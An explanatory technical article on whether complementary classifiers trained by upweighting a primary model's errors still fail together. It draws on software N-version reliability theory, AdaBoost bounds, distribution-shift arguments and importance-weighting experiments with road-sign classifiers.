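# Do complementary models trained on observed failures still fail together on unseen inputs?

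## What does it mean for two models to fail together?

In machine learning, a complementary model is a second model that engineers train to succeed where a first one, the primary model, went wrong. The usual method is error upweighting, which gives the examples the primary model got wrong more weight, or includes more copies of them, in the second model's training. For example, a car's first road-sign classifier might misclassify some of its training photographs, many of them showing signs that are in the dark or half hidden by branches. The engineers train a second classifier on the same photographs, give those it got wrong several times the weight, and install both classifiers. The car can then slow down or alert the driver when the two disagree about a sign, but it has no disagreement to act on when both give the same wrong answer.

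Any safety argument for the car therefore depends on how often both classifiers are wrong at once. Engineers have made similar arguments about ordinary software for decades. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signal control around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red whenever the results differed. Figures from Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, show the appeal of using several versions. Three versions that each fail on at most one demand in a hundred would all fail together on at most one in a million if their failures were independent. If the three always failed on the same demands, the system would be no better than a single version.

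A joint failure, also called a coincident failure or double fault, is an input on which both models are wrong. The two wrong answers need not match. If they differ, the disagreement is at least visible, but this helps little if the system has no safe state to fall back on.

### Three measures and a worked table

The joint failure rate is the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. The conditional failure rate is the share of the inputs the primary model gets wrong on which the second model also fails. If the models failed independently, the joint failure rate would equal the product of their error rates. A third measure is the ratio of the observed joint failure rate to that product. A ratio above 1 means that the models fail together more often than expected under independence.

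In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida trained several classifiers on photographs of Belgian traffic signs. One was a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, and another was a "dense" network made only of fully connected layers. Neither learned from the other's mistakes, so the pair illustrates the measures but provides no evidence about upweighting. The published totals for 2,520 test images are enough to calculate the whole table.

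| | Dense network right | Dense network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network right | 2,249 | 141 | 2,390 |
| Convolutional network wrong | 24 | 106 | 130 |
| Total | 2,273 | 247 | 2,520 |

Both models misread 106 of the 2,520 signs, a joint failure rate of 4.2%. If their errors were independent, error rates of 5.2% and 9.8% would produce about 13 joint failures, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 8.3. The dense network reads nine in ten signs correctly overall, but it misreads 106 of the 130 signs that its partner misreads, a conditional failure rate of 82%.

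The three measures can rank the same candidates differently. Machida also trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine (a method that separates classes by the widest gap), and the same calculations apply to each when paired with the convolutional network.

| Partner | Partner's own errors | Joint failures | Conditional failure rate | Ratio to independence |
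|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 247 | 106 | 82% | 8.3 |
| Random forest | 373 | 114 | 88% | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 294 | 93 | 72% | 6.1 |

The random forest has the lowest ratio but the most joint failures. It makes so many errors that chance alone would produce considerable overlap, which lowers its ratio. The ratio is useful for judging how dependent two models are, but a safety argument needs the joint failure rate. The conditional rate can also mislead, because it can fall when the primary model gets worse and adds failures that the second model does not share. Comparisons between pairs should therefore report both models' error rates alongside the joint failure rate.

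The joint failure rate is only a lower bound on the combined system's error rate, because the system can still choose the wrong model when one is right and the other is wrong. On handwritten digits, at least one of Machida's three models was right on 99.34% of the test images. A majority vote would have been right on 98.07%, compared with 98.91% for the convolutional network alone, because the two weaker models sometimes outvoted it.

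### Why separately built models share failures

Ratios above 1 occur even when the builders never speak to each other. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. (The idea dates from 1978, and people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models have made code easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.) Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a missile-interception program from one specification, and ran every program on a million random test cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. Yet in some cases eight programs failed on the same test. The programmers also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them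 the most trouble.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. Imagine the whole population of programs that a given way of working could produce, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. Draw two programs from the population independently. On any one input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) squared. Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this becomes

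P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two average error rates, which would be the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second term is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is never negative. Independence holds on average only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. This applies to good programs too, because the variance depends on how unevenly failures are spread.

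As an invented example, suppose that half of all road-sign images are taken in daytime and half at night, and that classifiers from a certain training recipe fail on 2% of the daytime images and 8% of the night images, with difficulty uniform within each kind. Each classifier then has an error rate of 5%, so if failures were independent, two classifiers would both fail on an average of 25 in 10,000 images. Two classifiers from this recipe will instead average 34 joint failures, because both are more likely to fail on night images.

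For neural networks, the population of programs corresponds to the set of networks that one training recipe produces with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the examples). An ordinary pair consists of the primary model and a second model trained in the usual way with a new seed. With the training data fixed and the seeds drawn separately, the two networks are independent draws in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, so their formula applies. Averaged over seeds, the rate at which an ordinary pair fails together is at least the product of the average error rates, whatever inputs it is given. This holds even though the networks share data and architecture, because θ already includes the effect of both. Salako and Strigini similarly treat programmers who went to similar schools as having common blind spots, though they may still work in complete isolation.

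The formula describes the average over many pairs, so a particular pair can have no joint failures at all. Eckhardt and Lee compare generalising from such a pair to declaring a coin biased after two heads in two tosses. The same caution applies to a single complementary pair that happens to do well.

### Can a pair do better than independence?

In theory it can. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two versions come from different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

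P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Covariance can also be negative, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be under independence. Suppose a second recipe for road signs reverses the first one's pattern, failing on 8% of daytime images and 2% of night images. Each model still has a 5% error rate, but a pair with one model from each recipe will average 16 joint failures in 10,000 images, compared with 25 if failures were independent and 34 for two models from the first recipe. In the extreme case, for every input, at least one of the two recipes produces models that never fail on it, so joint failures disappear even though both models still make errors.

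Littlewood and Miller's formula assumes that neither development influences the other. Error upweighting violates this assumption by design, because the second model's training depends on which mistakes the primary model made. Salako and Strigini extended the theory to such cases. At each input, the chance of joint failure becomes θA(x)θB(x) plus a further covariance, which is negative if the circumstances that make one version likely to fail there make the other likely to succeed. They point out that a developer may create this negative dependence deliberately. Error upweighting is an attempt to do so, and its guarantees depend on the reweighting rule and on which inputs the rule can affect.

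Training two models differently does not guarantee that they will fail differently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) distinguish diversity in how people build software versions, in the versions themselves, and in how the versions fail. People hope that each kind leads to the next, but only the last directly reduces joint failures.

Neural-network researchers took up this way of thinking in the 1990s. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, borrowed the vocabulary of software reliability and argued that a good ensemble (a set of networks whose outputs a system combines) has few coincident failures. Their test case was a simulated ship's diesel engine, in which small networks had to tell early fuel injection from late injection and from normal running. Nine networks that saw the same cylinder-pressure data and differed only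 in their starting weights failed on nearly the same inputs. Every pairwise correlation between their failures was above 0.9, compared with 0.56 for the two networks in the road-sign table. Using separate samples of pressure data lowered some of the engine correlations, the lowest to 0.17. When the networks in a pair used different measurements, such as pressure for one and temperature for the other, three quarters of the correlations were within 0.05 of zero.

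These early measurements of ordinary pairs rest on very few errors. The test set held 314 examples and a typical network got about five wrong, so one or two errors could change a correlation substantially. Sharkey and Sharkey also recommended boosting, which trains later networks on examples filtered by earlier ones and is closely related to the complementary model. They expected boosting to produce different patterns of failure, but the engine experiments used other methods.

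### Inputs unlike the training data

Sharkey and Sharkey defined diversity only relative to a test set, and acknowledged as a weakness that a different test set could change the result. The formulas also depend on the choice of inputs, since every average in them is taken over the inputs that occur in use. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that tests in one environment could not, with the methods of the time, predict its reliability in another.

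The support of a training distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, whether or not they appeared in the actual sample. If the training photographs came from cars in Belgian towns by day and by night, a picture of a Belgian stop sign on a rainy midnight is in the support even if nobody took one. Familiar inputs are new to the models but follow the same distribution as the training data, such as new photographs from the same cars on the same routes.

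A subpopulation shift changes the proportions of different kinds of input, all of which were present in training. In the invented example, moving the cars to night deliveries might raise the share of night images from half to nine tenths. Each image is as difficult as before and only the proportions change, so joint failures for two models from the first recipe rise from 34 to 58 per 10,000 images. The pair with reversed difficulties stays at 16. Anyone who knows the failure rates for each kind of input can calculate this change in advance.

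Domain shift, by contrast, introduces kinds of input absent from training, such as signs caked in snow. The rates for day and night do not determine how either model will behave on these signs. Both models might fail on half of them, even if their failures were complementary on the kinds of images they were trained for.

A model's behaviour outside the support depends heavily on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose that every stop sign in the photographs is red and octagonal, and that no other sign is red or octagonal. A classifier could rely on colour or shape with equal success. If the learning method favours colour, two networks it produces are both liable to miss a sun-bleached stop sign. Colour would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but stops doing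 so after the distribution changes.

Compared with an ordinary pair, a complementary pair can have fewer joint failures on unfamiliar inputs, show no improvement, or relocate failures from one kind of input to another. The comparison should be with an ordinary pair because almost any second model will get some of the primary model's failures right. Comparing with the primary model alone would therefore credit error upweighting with gains that a new seed produces by itself. Suppose that an ordinary pair fails jointly on 40 of 1,000 snowy signs and on 40 of 1,000 signs in fog. A complementary pair with 25 joint failures in each group has improved on both, and one with 40 in each has gained nothing. A pair with 15 in snow and 65 in fog shows relocation. Its total is 80, the same as the ordinary pair's, so an experimenter who pooled the two groups would conclude that upweighting had changed nothing.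 Deciding whether a difference is large enough to count as real requires repeated training runs and statistical tests.

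## What does upweighting a model's errors guarantee, and for which inputs?

Error upweighting comes from boosting, which repeats the step to train a series of models. Schapire introduced boosting in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), which proved that a learning method only slightly better than guessing can be used to build a model with an arbitrarily low error rate. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, sets the weights by a simple rule. One round produces a complementary pair, and simple algebra gives an upper bound on how often both models fail on the same training example.

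### One round of AdaBoost

Suppose the primary model sorts road signs into two classes, stop signs and all others, and gets a fraction e1 of the training photographs wrong. The photographs start with equal weights that sum to 1. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each correctly classified photograph by e1/(1 − e1), which is below 1 if the model gets more than half the photographs right, and leaves the other weights unchanged. This reduces the total weight of the correctly classified photographs from 1 − e1 to e1, the same as the total for the misclassified ones. After rescaling, half of the total weight is on the primary model's errors. With 1,000 photographs and 100 errors, the multiplier is 1/9, so each error counts nine times as much as each success.

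On the reweighted data, the primary model's error rate is one half, the same as random guessing. Schapire described the aim as being to "destroy this advantage" over guessing. A copy of the primary model would have the same error rate, so a second model with a lower error rate must be right on some examples that the first got wrong.

Let a be the second model's error rate on the examples where the first fails, and b its error rate where the first succeeds. Each applies to half of the weight, so the second model's weighted error is (a + b)/2. Writing that error as 1/2 − g, where g is the advantage over a coin toss, gives

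a + b = 1 − 2g.

Since b cannot be negative, a is at most 1 − 2g. The two models fail together on a fraction a of the primary model's errors, so

joint failure rate = e1 · a ≤ e1(1 − 2g).

If the primary model has an error rate of 10% and the second model has a weighted error of 10%, then g is 0.4 and joint failures make up at most 2% of the training sample. Two models with unweighted error rates of 10% would fail together on 1% of the sample if their failures were independent, which is half the bound. The actual rate depends on how the second model's errors divide between a and b.

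| a | b | Joint failures | Second model's ordinary error rate | Joint failures if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 18% | 1.8% |

All three second models have the same weighted error. The top-row model is right on 98% of the photographs, but the primary model is also wrong on every photograph it misclassifies. The bottom-row model is much less accurate but never fails together with the primary model. Joint failures are rarer than independence would predict only when a is smaller than b, which we can't determine from the weighted error alone. With two classes, models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the car would get no warning of any of these joint failures.

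A small advantage guarantees very little. The dense network in the earlier road-sign table fails on 82% of the images that the convolutional network gets wrong and on 6% of the rest. With AdaBoost's weights on those test images, the dense network's weighted error would be 44%, which is better than chance even though it wasn't trained to complement the convolutional network. AdaBoost can work with advantages this small because it normally combines models from many rounds in a weighted vote. With g = 0.05 in every round, the standard bound on the vote's training error reaches 1% after about 920 rounds. A complementary pair has only one round of reweighting, and with the same g and a primary error rate of 10%, the bound on its joint failures is 9%.

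Engineers may also choose a milder weighting than AdaBoost's. If each error counts three times as much as each success and e1 is 10%, the errors carry a quarter of the total weight. A weighted error of 10% then allows a to reach 40%, which raises the bound on joint failures from 2% to 4%. Heavier weights on the errors tighten the limit on a but make it harder to keep the weighted error low, because training then puts less weight on fitting the examples that the primary model already handles.

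### From the training sample to familiar inputs

Engineers can count the joint failures on the training sample, but they also need to know whether a and b stay the same on new images. Schapire's original method dealt with this by filtering a stream of fresh examples. For each example that the second model needs, the algorithm tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws examples until it finds one that the first model gets right, and on tails, until it finds one that the first model gets wrong. If the second model has a low error rate on this filtered stream, the algebra above applies to the whole training distribution and therefore to familiar inputs.

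This method needs examples that the primary model gets wrong. A model with a 10% error rate produces one in every ten examples on average, while a model with a 0.1% error rate produces one in every thousand. Schapire's algorithm avoids a long search for errors by stopping early if the first model is accurate enough.

With a fixed collection of photographs, engineers can estimate a and b on held-out images that neither model trained on. Suppose the primary model again fails on 10% of them, but the second model fails on 60% of those failures, compared with 20% in training. The joint failure rate on familiar inputs is then about 6%, which exceeds the 2% bound from the training sample. Large neural networks may show such gaps because they can fit every training example, and upweighting can then lose its effect.

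Schapire's theorem is about a vote among three models, so it does not by itself guarantee that the first two will rarely fail together. The third model trains on inputs where the first two disagree, and it decides the vote when they do. If each model has a 10% error rate on the distribution it trained on, the vote is wrong on 2.8% of familiar inputs in every row of the table, the same as for three independent models with 10% error rates. In the top row, the first two models fail together on 2% of inputs and disagree on another 8%, of which the third gets a tenth wrong. In the bottom row, they never fail together but disagree on 28%, and the third again gets a tenth of those wrong. In that case, a car with only the first two classifiers would have to slow down for more than a quarter of all signs.

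### When some familiar inputs become more common

There is a limit to how far a subpopulation shift can raise the joint failure rate. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in training and Q(x) its probability after the shift, and assume that the correct label for each input stays the same. As Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, the average loss after such a shift equals the training-distribution average once each input's loss is multiplied by the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). Here the loss can be 1 for a joint failure and 0 for anything else. If no input becomes more than B times as likely, then

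Q(both fail) ≤ B · P(both fail).

For a pair that fails together on 2% of familiar inputs, B = 20 gives a bound of 40%.

Some shifts do reach that figure. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a shift can concentrate on any subset containing a fraction α of the data, a fixed classifier's worst error rate is its average error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. (CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst cases.) The same reasoning applies to joint failures. With B = 20, the shift can concentrate on the worst 5% of inputs. These can include all of the 2% on which both models fail, so joint failures can make up two fifths of the new inputs. With B = 50, joint failures could make up all of the new inputs.

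AdaBoost's reweighting is a shift of this kind. When the primary model's error rate is 10%, the reweighting makes that model's errors five times as likely. For the pair in the top row of the table, joint failures rise from 2% of the original sample to 10% of the reweighted one, which is the most the bound allows for B = 5.

When engineers know which groups will become more common, B can be much smaller. In the earlier day and night example, raising the share of night images from 50% to 90% makes each night image 1.8 times as likely. The bound for two models from the first recipe is therefore 61 joint failures in 10,000 images, close to the actual figure of 58.

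The bound supports upweighting errors. If engineers know B but don't know which inputs will become more common, the pair with the fewest joint failures on familiar inputs also has the lowest worst-case rate of joint failure. But that pair may still fail together more often than another pair under the shift that actually occurs. Suppose a complementary pair fails together on 2% of familiar images, all taken at night, while an ordinary pair fails together on 3%, all taken by day. After the move to night deliveries, the complementary pair fails together on 3.6% of images and the ordinary pair on 0.6%.

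A pair of models with no joint failures anywhere in the support would still have none after any shift that stayed within the support. Zhai and colleagues use a related idea to protect against bad subpopulations. In one example, five models are each right on 90% of the data, and at least four are right on every example. Any one of these models can be wrong on every example in its worst tenth of the data. Picking one of the five at random for each input gives an expected error rate of at most 20%, even on the worst tenth for that random choice. Similarly, choosing at random between two models with no joint failures would give an expected error rate of at most 50%.

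Testing cannot easily establish that a pair has no joint failures. If a test on 1,000 familiar images finds none, the true rate could still be about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and B = 20 would raise that to 6%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can simply repeat it. They simulated this by filling a test set with copies of handwritten letters that a trained classifier had misread. The same attack would work against a pair if the adversary found an input that fooled both models. Repeating the input makes its density ratio enormous, even if it lies well inside the support.

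### Inputs outside the support

An input that could not occur in training has P(x) = 0. If it can occur after the shift, no finite B covers it. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, call such regions "blind spots" (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). They also define a quantity that helps when only some of the new inputs are unfamiliar. For any number k of at least 1, D_k is the total amount by which Q(x) exceeds k · P(x), added up over all inputs where it does. It follows that

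Q(both fail) ≤ k · P(both fail) + D_k.

Suppose one in ten new images shows a snow-covered sign, a kind of image that never appeared in training, and no other image becomes more than five times as likely. For a pair with a 2% joint failure rate on familiar inputs, the bound is 5 × 2% + 10%, or 20%. The 10% for snow assumes that both models fail on every snowy sign. If all the new images showed snowy signs, the bound would be useless because it would allow joint failures on every image.

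No proof can close this gap without further assumptions or information. Two worlds could have the same training photographs and labels but opposite labels for snowy signs. Any training procedure, with or without upweighting, would produce the same pair of models in both worlds, given the same random seeds. Whenever the two models agreed on a snowy sign, they would both be right in one world and both wrong in the other. The training data therefore cannot determine how often they fail together on such signs.

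Upweighting does not change this, because it only assigns weights to training examples. Two candidates for the second model that give the same answers on all the training photographs have the same a, b and g, even if they disagree about every snowy sign. The learning method's inductive bias determines which candidate training produces. Upweighting can still affect this indirectly. For instance, extra weight on dark photographs might lead to a model that relies more on a sign's shape than on its colour, which could help or hurt when there is snow on the sign.

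*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with small two-dimensional datasets that have gaps between groups of points. Two classifiers can agree on every training point in these datasets and disagree throughout the gaps. Yet ordinary training from different random starting weights produced essentially identical neural networks.

Ross and colleagues then tried negative correlation learning, which trains networks together and rewards them for making different predictions on the training data. At low settings of this reward, the networks still had identical decision boundaries (the lines where a classifier switches from one class to the other). At high settings, one network did no better than guessing. A carefully tuned intermediate setting moved the boundaries inside the region covered by the training data but left them unchanged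 outside it. They got clearly different boundaries with another method, which penalises two networks for responding to the same small changes in an input. These are toy problems, and negative correlation learning is not error upweighting, so we can't tell from these results what a complementary pair would do on photographs. But they show that models can differ on the training data and still extrapolate in the same way.

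Unlabelled examples from the new conditions provide some of the missing information. With two classes, the models cannot both be wrong when they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of snowy signs, they fail together on at most 70%, although one of them is wrong on each disputed sign. Goldwasser and colleagues use unlabelled examples in an algorithm that may decline to answer. It trains a classifier, then searches for others that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on many of the new inputs. It gives no answer on inputs where one of these classifiers disagrees with the first. This keeps errors rare on the new inputs and refusals rare on familiar ones, provided that the true labelling belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

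Kalai and Kanade assign a fixed penalty to each refusal and prove that the expected loss is at most that penalty times the distance between the training and test distributions, plus the usual error from learning with limited data. When the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1, so the algorithm can refuse every input and still satisfy the bound. A car that slows down whenever two classifiers disagree uses a similar principle, but it compares only those two. Even when they give a snowy sign the same label, other functions that fit the training photographs equally well may label it differently.

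These arguments don't imply that joint failures must be common outside the support. The real world may be the one of the two imagined worlds in which both models are right. A snowy stop sign still has eight sides, and two models that rely on shape might recognise it if enough of the outline is visible. Only one of them has to recognise it to prevent a joint failure. The arguments also don't show whether a complementary pair does better in snow than an ordinary pair, since either could have the more useful inductive bias.

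## Does upweighting change a deep network's errors on familiar inputs?

Upweighting has its clearest effect on models that cannot fit all of their training data. If no straight line separates two classes of points, for example, giving a few points extra weight moves the best line to favour those points over others. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it has no such trade-off.

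Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, so the example weights could still influence which one training produces. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that lower its loss. The most common loss for classification, cross-entropy, never quite reaches zero. Once the network classifies every example correctly, training can keep lowering this loss by scaling up the parameters, which makes the network more confident about every example.

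For a linear classifier with two classes, a short calculation explains why this weakens the weights. Let s be the overall size of the parameters and m an example's margin, which is its distance from the boundary on the correct side. When sm is large, the example's cross-entropy is close to e^(−sm). With a weight w it becomes

w · e^(−sm) = e^(−(sm − ln w)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln w from sm. A weight of 9 subtracts about 2.2, which matters a lot when sm is 5 but hardly at all when it is 500. As s grows, nearly all of the loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins. Gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Weighting an example by three is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not move this boundary.

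### Experiments with class weights

Theorists had already proved that linear models behave this way. Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested more realistic networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Training continued for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), long after the networks had fitted every photograph. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

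The networks also tended to agree about individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different seeds. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes much of the variation between seeds. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest effect on individual errors.

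If the same thing happens with error upweighting, the two networks will fail together about as often as two that differ only in their random seed. This is an inference, since Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes and did not count joint failures.

The weights took a long time to lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, but engineers typically train BERT on a new task for only three or four. Weights may therefore have a considerable effect in ordinary practice, because training stops before the effect fades.

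An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so keeps s from growing without limit, also preserved part of the effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, although Byrd and Lipton could only speculate about why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference. With an L2 penalty, the influence of the weighting depends on the strength of the penalty, so an engineer who gives each error nine times the weight of a success cannot tell from that number how much the second model will change.

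Discarding examples of one class had a lasting effect that reweighting the remaining examples did not undo. Unlike reweighting, discarding an example removes a point that the decision boundary would otherwise have to avoid.

### Why the effect fades, and how to keep it

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out how quickly the effect disappears. For a linear model on separable data, they bounded the distance between the trained classifier and the maximum-margin one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so it takes a million steps to halve the bound reached at 1,000. The bound is also smaller when the weights are concentrated on examples with small margins. These are often the examples that a first model gets wrong, so error upweighting may mainly help the second model reach the same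 classifier sooner. If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the solution.

The result for neural networks is weaker. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, networks trained with different example weights approach the same largest possible margin. This does not prove that they will make the same errors, because two networks can have the same smallest margin on the training data and still classify new images differently.

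Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argued that the problem comes from the loss, not the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as an example's score rises, so they replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, roughly as 1/(sm) in its simplest form. A weight of 9 then has the same effect as dividing the example's margin by nine, however large s becomes, so the weight continues to influence the boundary.

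The experiments used two datasets with unbalanced training images and balanced test images. One had ten times as many cats as dogs in its training set. The other contained celebrity faces to be classified by hair colour, and only 33 of its 3,255 training images came from the rarest combination of hair colour and gender. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs. The "stronger weights" exaggerate the differences between the standard weights. In every column except the last, training continued after the network had fitted every training example.

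| Data and loss | No weights | Standard weights | Stronger weights | Standard weights, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Cats and dogs, slower loss | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Faces, cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Faces, slower loss | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Weighting never helped networks trained to the end with cross-entropy, but it helped those trained with the slower loss on both datasets. Stopping early worked at least as well as changing the loss, and better on the faces. But the table has no unweighted network that stopped early, so we can't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of stopping. For the rarest group of faces, discarding images from the larger groups gave 72% accuracy, compared with 53% for the best weighted version of the slower loss. The accuracy from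 discarding images varied a lot between runs.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) looked more closely at the early phase in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but couldn't tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. A simplified mathematical model reproduced this pattern. It learns frequent distinctions first unless weights even out the learning speeds, and it reaches the same solution with or without them.

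Another way to preserve the effect is to train fewer parameters. In last-layer retraining, engineers retrain only a network's final layer on held-out data, which that layer often cannot fit perfectly. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) found that weights still work in this setting but need to be larger when data are scarce. Suppose a rare class makes up 20% of the data. With unlimited data, a weight of 4 would give both classes the same error rate. In the paper's idealised model, with one parameter for every five examples, the required weight is 7. With more than two parameters for every five examples, no finite weight is enough. The theory only roughly matched results on photographs of faces, but with 20 images for retraining, the heavier weight did much better on the class with the higher error rate.

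Engineers could use the same method to build a complementary model by retraining the last layer with extra weight on the examples the primary model got wrong. If they started from the primary model, the two models would share every earlier layer. If those layers discarded a detail of a sign, neither model could use it, however the last layer was retrained. Stromberg and colleagues weighted classes to balance accuracy across them and did not measure how much two models' errors overlap.

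### Finding failures to upweight

A primary model that fits all its training data also leaves no errors to upweight. Its error rate e1 is zero, so AdaBoost's multiplier e1/(1 − e1) is zero and reduces every example's weight to zero. Engineers must then look for failures in held-out data or in an earlier version of the model.

Collecting held-out failures leaves less data for training the primary model. Suppose engineers have 10,000 labelled photographs and a network that is right on 85% of new ones. Setting aside 2,000 photographs yields about 300 failures but leaves only 8,000 for training the primary model. The second model can then train on all 10,000, with extra weight on the 300. The 2,000 added photographs can have a lasting effect even if the weights do not, because they provide examples where the primary model's training set had none. For a fair comparison, the second model in an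 ordinary pair must therefore train on the same 10,000 photographs without the extra weight. Otherwise, the benefit of more data will look like a benefit of upweighting.

Engineers could also train five networks, each with a different fifth of the photographs left out, and collect each network's failures on the fifth it didn't see. This would yield about 1,500 failures, but they would come from five networks other than the primary model. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment, networks that differed only in their seeds often disagreed about cats and dogs, so many of these failures might not occur in the primary model.

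The other option is to stop training the primary model early and record its errors at that point, as the Just Train Twice method does. If the engineers deploy a version trained for longer, it may no longer make some of the errors that the second model learned to correct. If they deploy the early version, its errors match the recorded ones, but it may be less accurate.

Both methods collect mislabelled examples along with real failures. If a photograph of a stop sign is labelled "other" and the primary model correctly recognises the stop sign, its answer counts as an error. Upweighting then trains the second model to get that sign wrong. As the primary model improves, mislabelled examples make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 held-out photographs have the wrong label in a two-class task. A model that classifies 90% of the signs correctly, whether or not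 the label is right, will appear to make 1,080 errors, of which 90 are correct answers. A model that classifies 99% correctly will appear to make 198 errors, of which 99 are correct answers.

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, found such examples when they applied Just Train Twice to text. One of their datasets, FEVER, which consists of claims to check against evidence, included the claim that the song "Nice & Slow" came out in 1968, with evidence giving the date as 1998. The claim was labelled as supported, so when the model correctly classified it as refuted, this counted as an error.

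Chen and colleagues looked for outliers by measuring how far each example lay from the average of its class in the network's last hidden layer. They checked random samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples by hand. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers and 1 of the other examples had wrong labels. In MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the numbers were 10 and 4. Removing outliers from the error set before upweighting raised accuracy on MultiNLI's hardest group from 75.5% to 77.3%, but made no real difference on FEVER's hardest group. Most of the outliers they checked had correct labels, so this kind of filter can also remove genuine failures that the second model needs to train on.

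### A cascade of road-sign classifiers

Most of these experiments report the accuracy of one model at a time. *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to count the joint failures of a primary model and a second model that specialised in its difficult cases. The researchers built a cascade of three classifiers for 43 types of German road sign. The first classifier trained on all 35,209 training images. A separate network, the gate, estimated whether the first classifier would be right about each image and passed the image on if the gate was not confident enough that it would be. The second classifier trained only on the images that the gate passed on.

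This is a rough form of error upweighting. Images the gate accepted get no weight, and the rest include some the first classifier would have got right. Since the method discards examples, the argument about weights fading does not apply. Aldomà and colleagues also stopped training early.

The first classifier got 62.5% of the 12,630 test images right. The gate passed 5,272 images on, including 4,038 of the 4,738 that the first classifier got wrong. The two classifiers performed as follows on these images:

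| | Second right | Second wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right | 353 | 881 | 1,234 |
| First wrong | 1,425 | 2,613 | 4,038 |
| Total | 1,778 | 3,494 | 5,272 |

The second classifier failed on 65% of the images that the first got wrong and 71% of those the first got right. In the notation of the AdaBoost bound, a was smaller than b, as one would hope for in a complementary pair. Both classifiers failed on 49.6% of the passed-on images, compared with the 50.8% expected if their failures were independent, a difference of about 63 images. Sampling error would rarely produce such a gap in this many images if the failures were independent, but the results come from a single training run.

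The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 0.98, far below the 8.3 for Machida's pair of Belgian road-sign classifiers. Much of that difference could come from the gate, which removes most of the images that are easy for the first classifier. Removing images that both models get right lowers the ratio without changing either model. Removing 2,000 such images from Machida's table, for example, would lower its ratio from 8.3 to 1.7. Aldomà and colleagues do not report how the second classifier would have done on the images the gate accepted, 700 of which the first got wrong. Joint failures across the whole test set could therefore be between 20.7% and 26.2%.

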